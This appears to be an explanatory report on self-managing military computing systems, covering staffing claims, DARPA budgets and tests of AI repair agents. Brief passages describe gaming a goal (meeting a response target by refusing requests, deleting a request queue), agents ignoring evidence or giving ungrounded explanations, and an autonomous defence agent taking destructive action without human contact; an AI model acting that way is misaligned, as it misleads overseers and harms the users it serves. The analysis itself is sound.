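# Cutting military staff with self-managing computing systems: gains, dependence and oversight

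## What is a self-managing military computing system, and what work would it take over?

A self-managing system is a computing system that does some of its own configuration, maintenance and adaptation. This work otherwise falls to administrators, the people who install, configure, monitor, patch and repair computing systems. Armed forces employ many administrators, and since the early 2000s defence agencies have proposed self-managing systems partly in the hope of needing fewer. IBM introduced the term "autonomic computing" in 2001 for systems that manage themselves under goals that people set. In the same period, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used "cognitive computing" for systems meant to reason, learn and look after themselves.

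Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States publishes the most about how it staffs and runs its military computers. British, NATO and Chinese sources supplement it where they exist.

### A day on one network

*Career Pathway System Administrator (451)* (2020), the Interagency Federal Cyber Career Pathways Working Group's job description for federal employers, lists twelve core tasks. They include managing accounts and access, installing and updating servers, monitoring their configuration, keeping them to a security baseline, and planning and checking recovery from failure. Most of this is work on software and settings, which other software could in principle do. But the tasks also include repairing faulty hardware and writing local procedures, and about a third of the people in the role also work as technical support staff.

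The 2019 edition of the U.S. Army's manual on network operations sets out who manages the networks a division uses at its home base. A regional cyber centre oversees the network across a theatre, a network enterprise centre serves the base, and signal soldiers run the networks of the division and its brigades.

A newly arrived soldier needs an account, a mailbox and file storage. The network enterprise centre provides access to the base network and manages those services, while a cybersecurity cell in the division controls who may use the division's own systems. When the commander wants the network rearranged, perhaps because a command post is moving, the division's network management team plans and makes the change.

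The Army's network command develops software packages, the regional centre distributes them and warns every unit of upcoming patches, and the division's cybersecurity cell manages updates on its own machines. Under the manual, a commander may delay a directed change that would harm the unit's mission, but must comply as soon as the tactical situation allows. This provision matters for automation because the right time to patch a server can depend on facts that are not stored on it.

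The division's communications staff monitor the status of every network component and long-distance link. When something breaks, users call a service desk, and the base and the division each run one. The base centre passes problems it cannot solve to the regional centre. Inside the division, soldiers trace faults down to the cable, and the cybersecurity cell restores service. The same cell looks for anomalies that could indicate an attack, and the regional centre correlates events from across the theatre. All this work continues day and night because the brigades' signal soldiers must provide a network around the clock.

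So in the division and its brigades the administrators are largely in uniform. At fixed sites the mix of soldiers, civilians and contractors varies, and the Army's manual assigns tasks to organisations without specifying which of these groups does them. Air Force commanders assemble local support from military, civilian and contractor staff, and a 2023 memorandum directed bases to move their help desks and field support for standard office networks onto a single agreement with CACI as older contracts expire, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Streamlining the procurement of on-site IT labor support*. By May 2025 the Air Force had awarded six such field contracts.

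Contractors are even more prominent in security monitoring for the defence agencies. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counts 562 government staff and 1,919 contractors at the 14 cybersecurity providers outside the military services. The units that the services keep for themselves have 45,442 military and civilian staff and only 1,189 contractors. An automated system that handles security alerts might therefore displace contractors at a defence agency but military or civilian staff in a service's own unit.

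### Four kinds of self-management

IBM divided self-management into four properties, and engineers still use the division.

*Self-configuration* means that people state a policy and the system sets up its components to match. The Department of Defense's instruction on network management requires automated configuration management and "policy based network management". By 2008 the Army had put commercial configuration software on its battlefield network. Route Fifty's *Configuration management for the battlefield* (2008) gave as the reason that changes by human operators, minor or major, were the main cause of network outages. That is a trade-press claim about the networks of the time, not a measured share of failures, but it shows that the case for automation has rested on reliability as well as staff numbers.

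*Self-optimisation* means that a system adjusts its own use of resources to meet a performance goal. *Self-healing* means that it detects faults and corrects them or works around them. Software-defined wide area networking, which compares the available links, such as fibre and satellite, and decides which traffic goes over which, can do both. It self-optimises when it moves traffic off a slow link and self-heals when it routes around a severed one, though someone must still repair the link. In *Statement for the Record*, Stanton (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which he directs and which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, is adding this technology to its global backbone. In key theatres, he said, DISA already uses commercial technology to route traffic automatically and keep forces connected.

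*Self-protection* means a system identifies attacks and defends itself against them. DISA's example is artificial intelligence that analyses large volumes of data to find and block malware nobody has seen before. Stanton's statement is good evidence of what DISA is building, but it is poor evidence of how well the systems work, because he is the official responsible for them and gives no figures for failures, false alarms or hours of work saved.

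The four properties cover a good deal of the division's daily work: settings, patches, monitoring, much of fault diagnosis, restoring service and the first response to an alert. People would still have to handle cabling, replace broken hardware and help users who cannot explain what went wrong, and the commander would still decide when a reboot must wait. Stanton made a similar distinction when he told the senators that technology would take over tasks "already well understood" and leave the higher-order ones to staff.

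### Scripts, known repairs and AI agents

"Automation" covers systems that differ a great deal in what they can do without a person. Suppose the base's mail server stops responding.

An administrator can write a script in advance that restarts a server when it fails. The script runs the same steps whether the cause is a memory fault, a full disk or an intruder. Administrators have used such scripts for decades, and scripts alone do not make a system self-managing in any meaningful sense.

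A more capable system collects symptoms, estimates the most likely cause and chooses a repair from a list that engineers have prepared, such as restarting the service, switching to a standby server, restoring yesterday's configuration or sending traffic by another route. It repeats this cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and action, known as a control loop, for as long as it runs. The automatic routing that Stanton described belongs in this category. So does malware blocking, though people often misclassify it. The model that judges whether a file is malicious may be very sophisticated and may have learned from data, but the system still has a fixed set of responses if it can only block or allow the file.

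An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions with software tools. It works out a repair itself. When the mail server stops responding, the agent might read the logs, form a hypothesis, test it, and then write and load a new configuration file, perhaps one that nobody has written before.

In practice, these systems differ in how much engineers can check beforehand. Engineers can test a script from end to end. When a system picks repairs from a prepared list, they can test each repair, but not every circumstance in which the system might pick it or every sequence of picks. An agent has no complete list of repairs to test, so engineers have to rely on other safeguards, such as limits on its access, trials in a copy of the network, or a reliable way to undo its changes. The record of automatic rerouting is therefore weak evidence about agents, and vice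 versa, which is a reason to doubt staffing claims that lump them together.

How much a system can do is separate from how much it is allowed to do alone. Under *human approval*, often called "in the loop", a person must agree before the system acts. Under *human supervision*, often called "on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can stop or reverse it. Either arrangement can be used with any of the three kinds of automation. A cautious unit might require approval even for a script that reboots a server, while another might let an agent rewrite configurations under an administrator's supervision.

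The choice between approval and supervision directly affects staffing. Approval requires a qualified person to be available whenever the system wants to act, at any hour. Supervision removes the wait for approval, but somebody still has to notice a bad change in time and know how to undo it. If software reroutes traffic within a second, the supervisor cannot in practice stop it and can only reverse the change afterward. The Army's rule on delaying directed changes is in effect a form of human approval for changes that other people have ordered. Whoever installs a self-managing system on that network has to decide whether the commander keeps the same right over changes the system makes on its own.

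### Posts, watches and the tail

Promises of staff savings usually concern posts, meaning authorised staff positions, whether or not anyone fills them. American documents call these billets. The number of people can differ widely from the number of posts. GAO found one organisation with 34 authorised cyberspace billets and 92 people filling them, and another with 27 billets and nine people. Abolishing posts therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of administrators, which can also fall while every post remains.

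Some posts exist to keep a watch, a duty position that someone must fill around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one watch takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness or training.

Many of the proposals are motivated by the tooth-to-tail ratio, the number of fighting personnel relative to the number who support them. Administrators count as support personnel, so the ratio rises if automation lets a force remove their posts or turn them into combat posts. It also rises if the force hands the same work to a contractor and counts only people in uniform. Anyone assessing a claimed saving needs to know whether software or a contractor such as CACI took over the work, because from outside, a base with fewer uniformed administrators looks much the same in either case.

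American officials now mostly promise to redeploy people. Stanton told the senators that DISA's new network for military headquarters would shift skilled staff from "routine systems management" to operational planning and direct support of the forces. An Air Force official similarly said the CACI contract would let service members refocus on mission needs. Neither said how many posts would be saved. Cuts have come anyway, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Stanton had told Congress in May 2025 to expect a 10 per cent reduction in DISA's workforce of 20,000, during a partial hiring freeze at the Pentagon.

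### How many people do this work

The best current figure for the US military's IT and cyber workforce is about 240,000 people, made up of about 171,000 military and civilian personnel and some 70,000 contractors. It comes from *Forging the Future* (Gorak, 2026), a set of slides from the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, dated March 2026. The slides also list about 21,000 military and civilian vacancies.

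The total covers much more than administration, including software engineers, intelligence staff and the people who carry out cyber attacks. The category closest to the division's daily work is "Cyber IT", at 53 per cent. That would be roughly 127,000 people if the percentage covers contractors, and about 91,000 if it covers only military and civilian staff.

The slide's military and civilian subtotals add up to 175,000 people, but its stated total is 171,000. For authorised posts, the subtotals add up to 200,000 and the stated total is 184,000. Some of the data may also be older than the date on the cover, because a source note on the slide cites remarks by a White House official in September 2024. The rise from the 225,000 that Breaking Defense gave for November 2024 does not prove that the workforce grew. DefenseScoop, citing a later GAO review, reported that the department's whole civilian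 workforce fell from 778,188 to 695,248 over roughly the same period, although Gorak notes that cyber jobs are exempt from the hiring freeze.

GAO's own count, for the end of 2024, is far smaller, at 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors in 434 organisations. It covers only units that exist to conduct cyberspace operations, which include attack and defence as well as running networks. About a third of the government personnel, 20,046 people, serve in Air Force communications squadrons that run networks. GAO had to send questionnaires to 134 organisations and then track down 360 more, because the department had no ready way to identify these people. The Pentagon therefore cannot say with any precision how many administrators it has as a base for a promised percentage cut.

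GAO's count also omits administrators in other kinds of unit, including those who fill 3,038 Navy posts for running networks aboard ships. Those posts matter here because the computing systems in question include those built into ships, aircraft and air defences, as well as office networks and data centres. Choosing targets is a separate subject with its own law and literature. In an air-defence battery, software that detects a failed radar processor and moves its work to a spare is managing a computing system, but software that selects which aircraft to engage is not, even if it runs on the same machine.

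## What did the original proposals promise, and what became of them?

The first proposals for self-managing military systems were mainly about complexity. Their argument implied that the military could save staff, but this became the stated purpose only a few years later. Brachman and Lemnios (2002), the director and deputy director of DARPA's office for computing research, made the case to academic computer scientists in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, hoping to attract research ideas from them.

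### The complexity argument

Brachman and Lemnios blamed the hardware industry's success for the growing complexity of computing systems. As processors became faster and storage cheaper, engineers used the extra capacity to build larger systems, until many were "virtually impossible for humans to understand, use, or maintain". Most of a system's lifetime cost now came after production. Each added component could fail or give an intruder another way in, and operators needed more and more training.

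The two officials proposed making systems "more responsible for their own behavior and maintenance". A cognitive system would learn from experience and advice, reconfigure itself when its surroundings changed, and examine what had gone wrong after a fault. It would explain what it was doing and why, and non-experts would be able to configure, maintain and operate it. The officials outlined research in stages, from software that could help debug itself to large systems of many cooperating parts. They set no dates and did not estimate how many posts the work might cut.

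IBM had identified a similar problem in business. In 2001 Paul Horn, its head of research, warned that there would soon be too few skilled people to keep the world's computer systems running. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), turned the idea into an engineering programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. In their design, each component, such as a server or a database, has a manager program that runs a control loop over it to meet the administrators' goals.

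IBM was worried about a shortage of administrators, which automation can relieve without cutting staff. A company that avoids hiring 50 more administrators saves money but still employs as many as before. Military proposals often confuse relieving a shortage with cutting staff. A force that cannot fill its posts may benefit from automation even if it cannot abolish any of them.

Software that reasons about a system and repairs it is itself a large system. In 2002, Brachman and Lemnios expected cognitive systems to be "complex combinations" of fast reactions, slower deliberation, and reflective processes that keep track of the system itself. If the problem was that nobody understood existing systems, their proposal would add another that few people would understand.

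This objection is serious but not decisive. Programmers rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, though most could not say how a compiler works. Hiding complexity is acceptable when the hidden part rarely fails and an expert is available when it does. The two officials also had a partial answer, because a system that could explain its own actions would be easier to understand than an ordinary system of the same size. But their whole case then depends on one of the hardest capabilities on their list. Without reliable explanations, a non-expert can run the system only while it works, and an expert repairing it must understand both the original system and the software that has been changing it.

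Kephart and Chess wanted autonomic systems to guard against inconsistent or dangerous goals, since administrators would make mistakes in setting them. They also considered predicting how large numbers of interacting manager programs would behave an unsolved scientific problem.

### How staffing became the stated purpose

DARPA gave cognitive computing its own budget line for fiscal year 2005, following the wishes of Congress. In its justification, *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2005), DARPA promised that systems that learn and reason "will reduce the requirement for skilled system administrators" and make maintenance dramatically cheaper. It was still using the same sentence six years later. DARPA did not say how many administrators were then employed or how many it expected to remain.

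Two years later, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told a House subcommittee that the agency had renamed its "Cognitive Computing" research thrust "Increasing the Tooth to Tail Ratio" (Tether, 2007, *Statement by Dr. Tony Tether*). He said the new name better conveyed the thrust's fundamental purpose, "getting a larger proportion of our forces into the fight". The thrust now also included machine translation and supercomputing, and Tether promised that it would reduce the need for clerks, command-post staff and linguists, as well as administrators. Supercomputing was meant to speed up weapons design, which fits the new name badly, so the change was probably made partly for presentation.

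The testimony contains very few measurements of how automation had affected staffing. The clearest comes from a different research thrust, in which software on trial with the U.S. Navy's Sixth Fleet had raised the number of ships that sailors could monitor during a watch from tens to thousands. If the figure is right, that is a large gain in output from the same watch, but Tether did not claim that the fleet needed fewer people to keep it.

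DARPA's own budget papers gave a reason for caution. *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2007) said that the workload on service members was steadily increasing, despite the automation already installed throughout defence systems, because the forces had reduced their manpower. *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2008) repeated the passage. DARPA concluded that the forces had installed the wrong kind of automation, since their computers could not configure themselves and left users to operate and maintain them. That may be right, but the evidence also fits a less hopeful view, that new systems bring new work.

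### The Personalized Assistant that Learns

The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme was supposed to shrink command posts. It accounted for $39.2 million of the $165.4 million budgeted for cognitive computing in fiscal 2007. David Gunning, its manager, told a trade magazine that the software would run in the background, track what a user did, and learn to find similar information and perform similar tasks. Robinson reported in *Virtual Assistant Era Looms* that Gunning insisted the software learn "in the wild", meaning during normal use and without help from programmers.

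The research institute SRI International led a large part of the work. SRI's *Delivering the technologies that keep America safe* describes that part as a five-year, $150 million effort involving more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. A companion project focused on the large volume of e-mail that a headquarters receives in a crisis.

Tether told Congress that PAL would "radically reduce manpower and labor required in command posts and in the field". In a later retrospective, DARPA added that command centres with fewer staff could be smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. This is a stronger military argument than cost alone, because it applies even if the officers released from the command post are still employed somewhere safer.

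Robinson gives one of the few staffing figures connected with the programme, reporting that 12 senior officers worked in shifts to prepare the air tasking order, the plan that assigns aircraft to missions. Each order took 72 hours to prepare and a new one came out every 24 hours, so three were always in preparation. PAL was meant to support the officers with data and communications. Robinson predicts that such software would reduce the number of officers but does not estimate by how many.

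None of those officers was an administrator. They used computers to plan air operations, and PAL would have taken over some of their office work. DARPA made its promise about administrators in the description of the project that funded PAL, but PAL was not designed to patch servers or restore a failed network. Most of the work on self-repair was in a separate programme, Self-Regenerative Systems, which aimed to build systems that could recover their full function after a fault or an attack. It received $12.8 million in fiscal 2007, less than 8 per cent of the total. DARPA was therefore promising to reduce the number of administrators while spending far more on tools for officers.

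In its 2008 budget papers, DARPA named five candidate systems for PAL technology, including the Navy and Marine Corps' shared office network, where a tool for administrators would have had many uses. The clearest case of PAL technology in operational use is the Army's Command Post of the Future, software with which commanders and their staffs share maps and plans. *Learning by Demonstration Technology for Military Planning and Decision Making* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2011) describes the PAL technology that the Army began using in the summer of 2010. The software learns a procedure from a user's demonstration and can then carry it out automatically. According to the paper, this reduced users' workloads by automating repetitive and time-consuming tasks. The unit that received it changed the way it operated to make more use of the automation.

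*Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes the Command Post of the Future as standard equipment for virtually every Army unit, with thousands of systems deployed since 2004. Those figures cover the whole command system and do not show how many people used the learning feature. The researchers had also helped to build the technology they were reporting on.

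Still, part of the 2002 vision had come true. Officers who could not program could now automate some of their own work, although their computers needed administrators as before. PAL's best-known result was civilian. Research from the programme led to the 2007 launch of Siri Inc., whose voice assistant Apple later acquired.

### What happened to the money

DARPA originally expected its cognitive computing budget to slightly more than double, from $149.8 million in fiscal 2005 to $309.2 million in fiscal 2011, according to the 2005 papers. Congress cut $35 million from the main project in fiscal 2006, according to *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2006), and another $41.2 million from the programme the following year. DARPA lowered its projection for 2011 in each of the later editions listed here until the figure settled at about $90 million in DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2010) and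 *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2011).

| Date of budget papers | Budget for the current fiscal year ($ million) | Figure for fiscal 2011 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 149.8 | 309.2 |
| February 2006 | 163.4 | 246.2 |
| February 2007 | 180.0 | 219.2 |
| February 2008 | 174.7 | 134.4 |
| February 2010 | 144.2 | 90.1 |
| February 2011 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

The table makes the decline look steeper than it was, because DARPA moved some of the work to other budget lines. It transferred the self-repair research to its information assurance programme and the more mature parts of PAL to a line for technology close to military use. For fiscal 2011 it opened a new line, *Machine Intelligence*, with $44.7 million, and moved its machine reading research there. That line and the $90.1 million left under cognitive computing total $134.8 million, almost exactly what DARPA had forecast in 2008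 for cognitive computing alone. The last fall in the right-hand column therefore appears to result from reclassifying the spending.

The earlier falls are harder to dismiss. Even with the new line included, the 2011 figure was more than $170 million below the 2005 forecast. Congressional cuts account for some of that gap, and DARPA cited them when it stretched out its plans. At least one reduction was unrelated to the merits of the research. In fiscal 2009 the programme lost $11 million in a reprogramming that helped to pay for swine flu vaccine.

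DARPA asked for only $49.4 million for fiscal 2012, citing among other reasons the completion of PAL. The budget line received $15.8 million in fiscal 2014 and nothing afterwards. Research programmes end, and DARPA's job is to hand promising work to the armed services, so the closure does not show that the technology failed. But the promise about administrators had come from this budget line, and once it closed, no programme managers remained under that heading who could be asked whether the saving had been achieved.

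### A saving without a number

The last set of papers nevertheless presents the staff savings as already achieved. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2015), prepared for the fiscal 2016 budget, describes capabilities that "reduced staffing requirements by providing greater autonomy" in settings with limited resources. Earlier editions discussed staffing in the future tense.

The document contains no staffing figure. Its section on performance metrics only refers back to the list of accomplishments, which covers two projects. A $3.5 million project developed robots that could handle objects without human control. That year it produced algorithms that located and identified objects, and ran a series of experiments to evaluate them. A $12.3 million project built mobile apps for soldiers and demonstrated that they worked across different kinds of network. DARPA gave no count of posts, people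 or hours before and after either project. Neither project was about administering computers, although a more capable robot might reduce the load on the person controlling it.

Much of the mission statement repeats the 2011 wording with the verbs changed from future to past tense, probably because the programme was closing. The reference to "skilled system administrators" had also disappeared, leaving a vaguer claim about staffing in general. Whatever the reason for the wording, this sentence is not reliable evidence that cognitive computing reduced the number of staff needed.

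No public evaluation of PAL appears to have counted command-post staff after the Army adopted it, either. Myers and colleagues report lighter workloads, which are a real benefit but don't show whether staff numbers fell. Tether quoted an officer back from Iraq who thought PAL could save "countless man-hours", which commanders might give to other tasks or use to free soldiers for combat. The officer said this before the Army had adopted the tool. In February 2010, a few months before PAL's first operational use, DARPA was still promising "dramatic manpower reductions".

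The Army decided how many people its command posts needed, so the Army, rather than DARPA, would have had to measure any change. Tether reminded the subcommittee that DARPA rarely develops a system to the point where forces can use it in the field. The staffing promise of the 2000s is best described as untested, because the record gives no good reason to believe it but does not refute it.

### Where no administrator is on hand

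Another argument for self-managing systems is that some military computers operate where no expert can reach them. These computers must either maintain themselves or go unmaintained, so the argument holds even if no jobs are cut.

Tether made a form of this argument in the same testimony, under a different research thrust. He told the subcommittee that if networks were to work at the speed battle required, "people can no longer be central to establishing, managing, and administering them". DARPA had already developed radios for soldiers on foot that formed a network by themselves and restored it when links failed, and the Army was building the technology into its new radios. The radios gave an infantry squad moving through a city a network it could not otherwise have kept running, but they saved no post there, because such a squad has no network administrator.

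In the late 2010s, Alexander Kott of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and his colleagues in a NATO research group described a more ambitious design, an autonomous agent that would defend a military computer from the inside, for example on a vehicle or a drone. The agent runs a control loop that looks for attacks on the machine and responds to them. It can learn from the results and cooperate with agents on other machines. Human controllers can direct it when they have a link to it. But the group assumed that an enemy would often jam communications and that the agent might have to stay silent to avoid detection, so it had to be able to do most of its work alone.

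That work could include destructive actions, such as deleting software that the agent classifies as hostile. Kott and his colleagues accepted that the agent would sometimes be wrong and might damage the system it was protecting. They argued that commanders should weigh this risk against the harm an enemy would do if the agent did nothing. They published a reference architecture, a plan for others to build from, so it is evidence of what military researchers thought necessary, not of how well such an agent performs.

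When no administrator is available, the automation can meet a lower standard. A self-managing system at a home base has to compare well with a trained administrator who could do the same job, but on a drone that has lost its link, it only has to do better than nothing. An agent that stopped half of all intrusions and rarely caused damage would be a poor replacement for the base's staff but could still be worth installing on the drone.

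For the same reason, success in such places would be little evidence of whether the base could manage with fewer people. But in its 2005 budget papers, DARPA put the sentence about needing fewer skilled administrators directly before one about the needs of an expeditionary force, as if both supported the same conclusion. An expeditionary force may well need systems that can manage themselves for days, but it also needs people to write, test and update the software, and most of them will count as part of the tail.

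## How does a system configure and repair itself, and how well does it do so in tests?

IBM's researchers divided the control loop into four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge. The AI agents that researchers tested in 2026 follow much the same cycle.

### The control loop

In the *monitor* step, the system collects readings, such as how long a server takes to respond, how much memory the server has free and which errors appear in its logs. The system discards most of these readings because a busy network produces far more than any later step can use.

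In the *analyse* step, the system compares the readings with what it expects and estimates the cause of any difference. For example, when a server is slow, full memory suggests a different fault than a growing number of disk errors does.

In the *plan* step, the system selects a change that should bring the server back in line with the goals people have set. In the *execute* step, it makes the change, usually with the same commands an administrator would type. The next round of monitoring shows whether the change worked.

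The shared *knowledge* includes a map of which components depend on which, a record of recent changes, the normal range of each reading, the available repairs and the goals. Engineers write some of this and the system gathers the rest. An error in this knowledge affects every step. If the map doesn't show that two servers share a power supply, the system will misdiagnose a power fault, choose the wrong repair and probably misjudge the result.

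Self-configuration uses the same loop, but responds to differences from a policy instead of faults. Suppose the policy requires every server to run an approved version of the mail program and to accept connections only from the base network. When someone plugs in a new server, the system compares the server's settings with the policy, installs the program and blocks other connections. It will also reverse any setting that an administrator later changes by hand, which is useful if the change was a mistake but not if it was an emergency workaround.

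### A slow server at a forward base

Suppose a server at a forward base normally answers supply requests within a fifth of a second, but one morning it takes four seconds. The numbers are invented, but a system that picks from prepared repairs can make calculations with figures like these.

Monitoring shows that the server's memory is nearly full and that it received a software update overnight. The system estimates from past incidents that there is a 60 per cent chance that a program is leaking memory, which means it fails to release memory it no longer needs. It estimates a 30 per cent chance of a bad setting in the update and a 10 per cent chance of a failing disk.

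Engineers have prepared three repairs:

- A restart takes the server offline for 4 minutes and cures only a memory leak.
- Failover, which moves the work to a standby server, takes 15 minutes because the standby must first copy recent data over a slow link. It gets round a leak or a failing disk. It does not cure a bad setting, because the standby received the same update.
- Rollback, which returns the server to its state before the update, takes 6 minutes and cures only the bad setting.

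If the repair fails, the base waits for an administrator and loses 60 minutes of service. The expected loss in minutes is therefore the repair time plus 60 times the chance that the repair fails.

| Repair | Minutes offline | Chance of success | Expected service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 4 | 60% | 4 + 0.4 × 60 = 28 minutes |
| Failover | 15 | 70% | 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes |
| Rollback | 6 | 30% | 6 + 0.7 × 60 = 48 minutes |

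The system restarts the server, even though failover is more likely to work, and then checks whether response times have recovered. If they have not, the failed restart rules out the leak, which raises the chance of a bad setting to 75 per cent and of a failing disk to 25 per cent. On the second pass, rollback has an expected loss of 21 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for failover, so the system rolls back the update.

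If the system is allowed to try restart, rollback and failover in that order before anyone calls an administrator, the expected loss falls to 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 15, or about 8 minutes, excluding time spent checking. Most of the gain over a single attempt comes from the system checking its work and trying again, which is why a faulty check is so damaging.

The estimates may be wrong. If the overnight update was defective, the true chance of a bad setting might be 60 per cent and of a leak only 30 per cent. Rollback would then be the best first repair, with an expected loss of 30 minutes against 46 for a restart. The system would still restart first, because its estimates come from older incidents. This mistake wastes fairly little time if the check exposes it. But if the system counts the server as healthy whenever it answers a test message, it will stop after the restart while real supply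 requests keep timing out.

Even a good check can miss a memory leak if it runs only briefly. Restarting the server empties its memory, so it passes every test, but the leak fills the memory again by the next day. The system could restart the server every morning for months without anyone learning of the defect.

The goal may also be badly stated. This calculation treats every lost minute as equal, but if a convoy is about to load, 4 minutes offline could do more harm than an hour of slow service at night. The commander knows about the convoy, but the system has no record of it. If the update closed a security hole, rollback reopens it, and a goal that mentions only response time doesn't account for that. A system could even meet a target of "answer within one second" by refusing most requests. Engineers can write these considerations into the goal only if they think of them.

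### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent might instead read the slow server's logs, compare the settings before and after the update, and find that the update had cut the permitted number of database connections from 200 to 20. It could then write a command to restore that one setting. This repair would take seconds and keep the rest of the update, including any security fix, so it is better than all three prepared repairs.

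The table has no row for the agent's repair, however, and the command's success rate is unknown if nobody has run it on that kind of server before. The same freedom would also let the agent delete the queue of waiting requests, which would make the server fast again but discard what users had asked for. The agent's permissions and the means of undoing its changes therefore matter much more than they do with prepared repairs.

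One design, *Stratus*, deals with this by treating a repair like a bank transaction, which either completes or leaves the account as it was. It divides detection, diagnosis and repair among several agents and returns the system to a safe state if a repair fails. *Stratus* repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of tests, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research.

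Agents also depend heavily on being able to inspect the system they are repairing. In 900 experiments on the live core of a 5G mobile network, described in the same review, agents succeeded in 10.9 per cent of repairs without tools for inspecting and operating the network and in 61.1 per cent with them. A larger AI model did not guarantee success. The 5G core is the closest of these test systems to a military communications network, but it was a testbed, not a network with paying users.

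In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 60 to 72 per cent of the agents' tool calls only read the state of the system. The agents typically made 19 to 28 of these calls before their first change, much as a careful administrator would. But they tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault and ignored it.

### ClearView and the Cyber Grand Challenge

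Self-repair was the aim of DARPA's Self-Regenerative Systems programme. A good early test of self-repair is ClearView, which repaired programs while they were running. While a program worked normally, ClearView learned conditions that always held, such as a certain number never being negative. When a detector caught an attack, ClearView looked for conditions that the attack had broken. It then created patches that enforced those conditions by changing a stored value or the path the program took, and kept the patch that left the program running best.

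To test ClearView, DARPA hired an outside team to attack an early version of the Firefox browser with ten exploits. The team had access to the ClearView developers' material. ClearView blocked all ten attacks. *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) reports that for seven of them it produced patches that let the browser survive the attack and process later input correctly. The attackers also tried to trick ClearView into applying a harmful patch, but it identified and discarded such patches when it evaluated them. A working patch took about five minutes on average, according to *Software That's Resilient Against Hacker Attack* (2009).

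Seven out of ten is a good result against a hostile team, although the system's developers reported it themselves. All ten exploits were of one class, the injection of hostile code, and the test covered only one program. Success was also easy for ClearView to measure, because a browser that crashes has obviously failed. Such a system would have much more difficulty detecting failure in a supply server that gives wrong answers without crashing.

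In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, autonomous systems looked for flaws in programs, attacked their opponents' copies and patched their own. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that later won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the contest's setting as a controlled testbed of simplified programs.

Competitors in the contest earned points for security but lost points if a patched program stopped performing its function, ran more slowly or used more memory. Installing a patch also interrupted the service. A system could therefore lose more by patching a flaw than by leaving it alone, especially if no opponent had found it. The same trade-off applies to the server at the forward base, where the repair also takes the service offline.

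### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, moved from simplified programs to real open-source software. Organisers planted flaws in the software, and each team's system had to find and patch them without help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call the challenge the largest competition so far for autonomous systems of this kind. Teams could not touch their systems after deploying them, so a single internal failure could stop a system for good, as *PatchIsland* (2026) points out. The contest therefore tested the systems' reliability as well as their skill at repair.

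DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. These are 86 and 68 per cent of the 63 flaws planted, up from 37 and 25 per cent at the semifinal in August 2024. Early reports gave 77 and 61 per cent for the final because DARPA had not yet corrected its count of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

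The 43 patches were 68 per cent of all planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found; DARPA's announcement mistakenly gives 68 per cent as the share of "identified" flaws that were patched. More importantly, the totals combine the work of all seven teams, counting a flaw as found if any one system found it. An organisation that installed only the winning system should therefore expect a lower rate.

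The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and provided 11 patches for such flaws. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA compares that cost with the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison somewhat understates the systems' cost, because it leaves out the two years spent building them and the time software maintainers need to review their output.

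DARPA released four of the seven systems as open-source software on the day it announced the winner and promised to release the rest within weeks. It also offered $1.4 million in further prizes to teams that integrated the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. These steps make the tools available but are not evidence that any military network has run them.

Even widespread adoption would affect administrators less than one would expect from the numbers, because the systems repair source code, a job done mainly by software developers. Someone must still accept the patch, build a new version, test it against local equipment and choose a time to install it. If the tools find flaws faster than people did, administrators may have more patches to install.

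### AI agents that run live services

Site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, is much closer to what administrators do. To test agents at it, researchers usually set up an application such as an online shop, simulate customers using it, break something and ask the agent to deal with it. Most of the applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and connects programs across a group of machines.

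*ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents built on the leading models of the time resolved only 11.4 per cent of its site reliability scenarios. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, May 2026) reported that frontier models still scored below 50 per cent on a new version, in which they had to identify the cause of a failure but not repair it. The scores by model in the table below come from the website tokenfeed, a weaker source than the organisations that ran the test.

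Diagnosis tests have two weaknesses. They may give agents information that a real administrator would have to discover. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpenRCA, a widely used collection of 335 failures from telecom, banking and market systems, gives every agent the number of causes to look for. Agents may also reach the right answer without sound reasoning. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the researchers behind OpenRCA's successor found that many correct answers were not grounded in the evidence. This matters when a supervisor has to decide whether to approve a repair based on the agent's explanation.

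A system can also diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, collected 302 incidents from an online shop. The strongest systems built on language models identified the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7 per cent of incidents, but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 per cent. A typical error was to restart a service that could not find another service's network address, which does not fix the broken address lookup.

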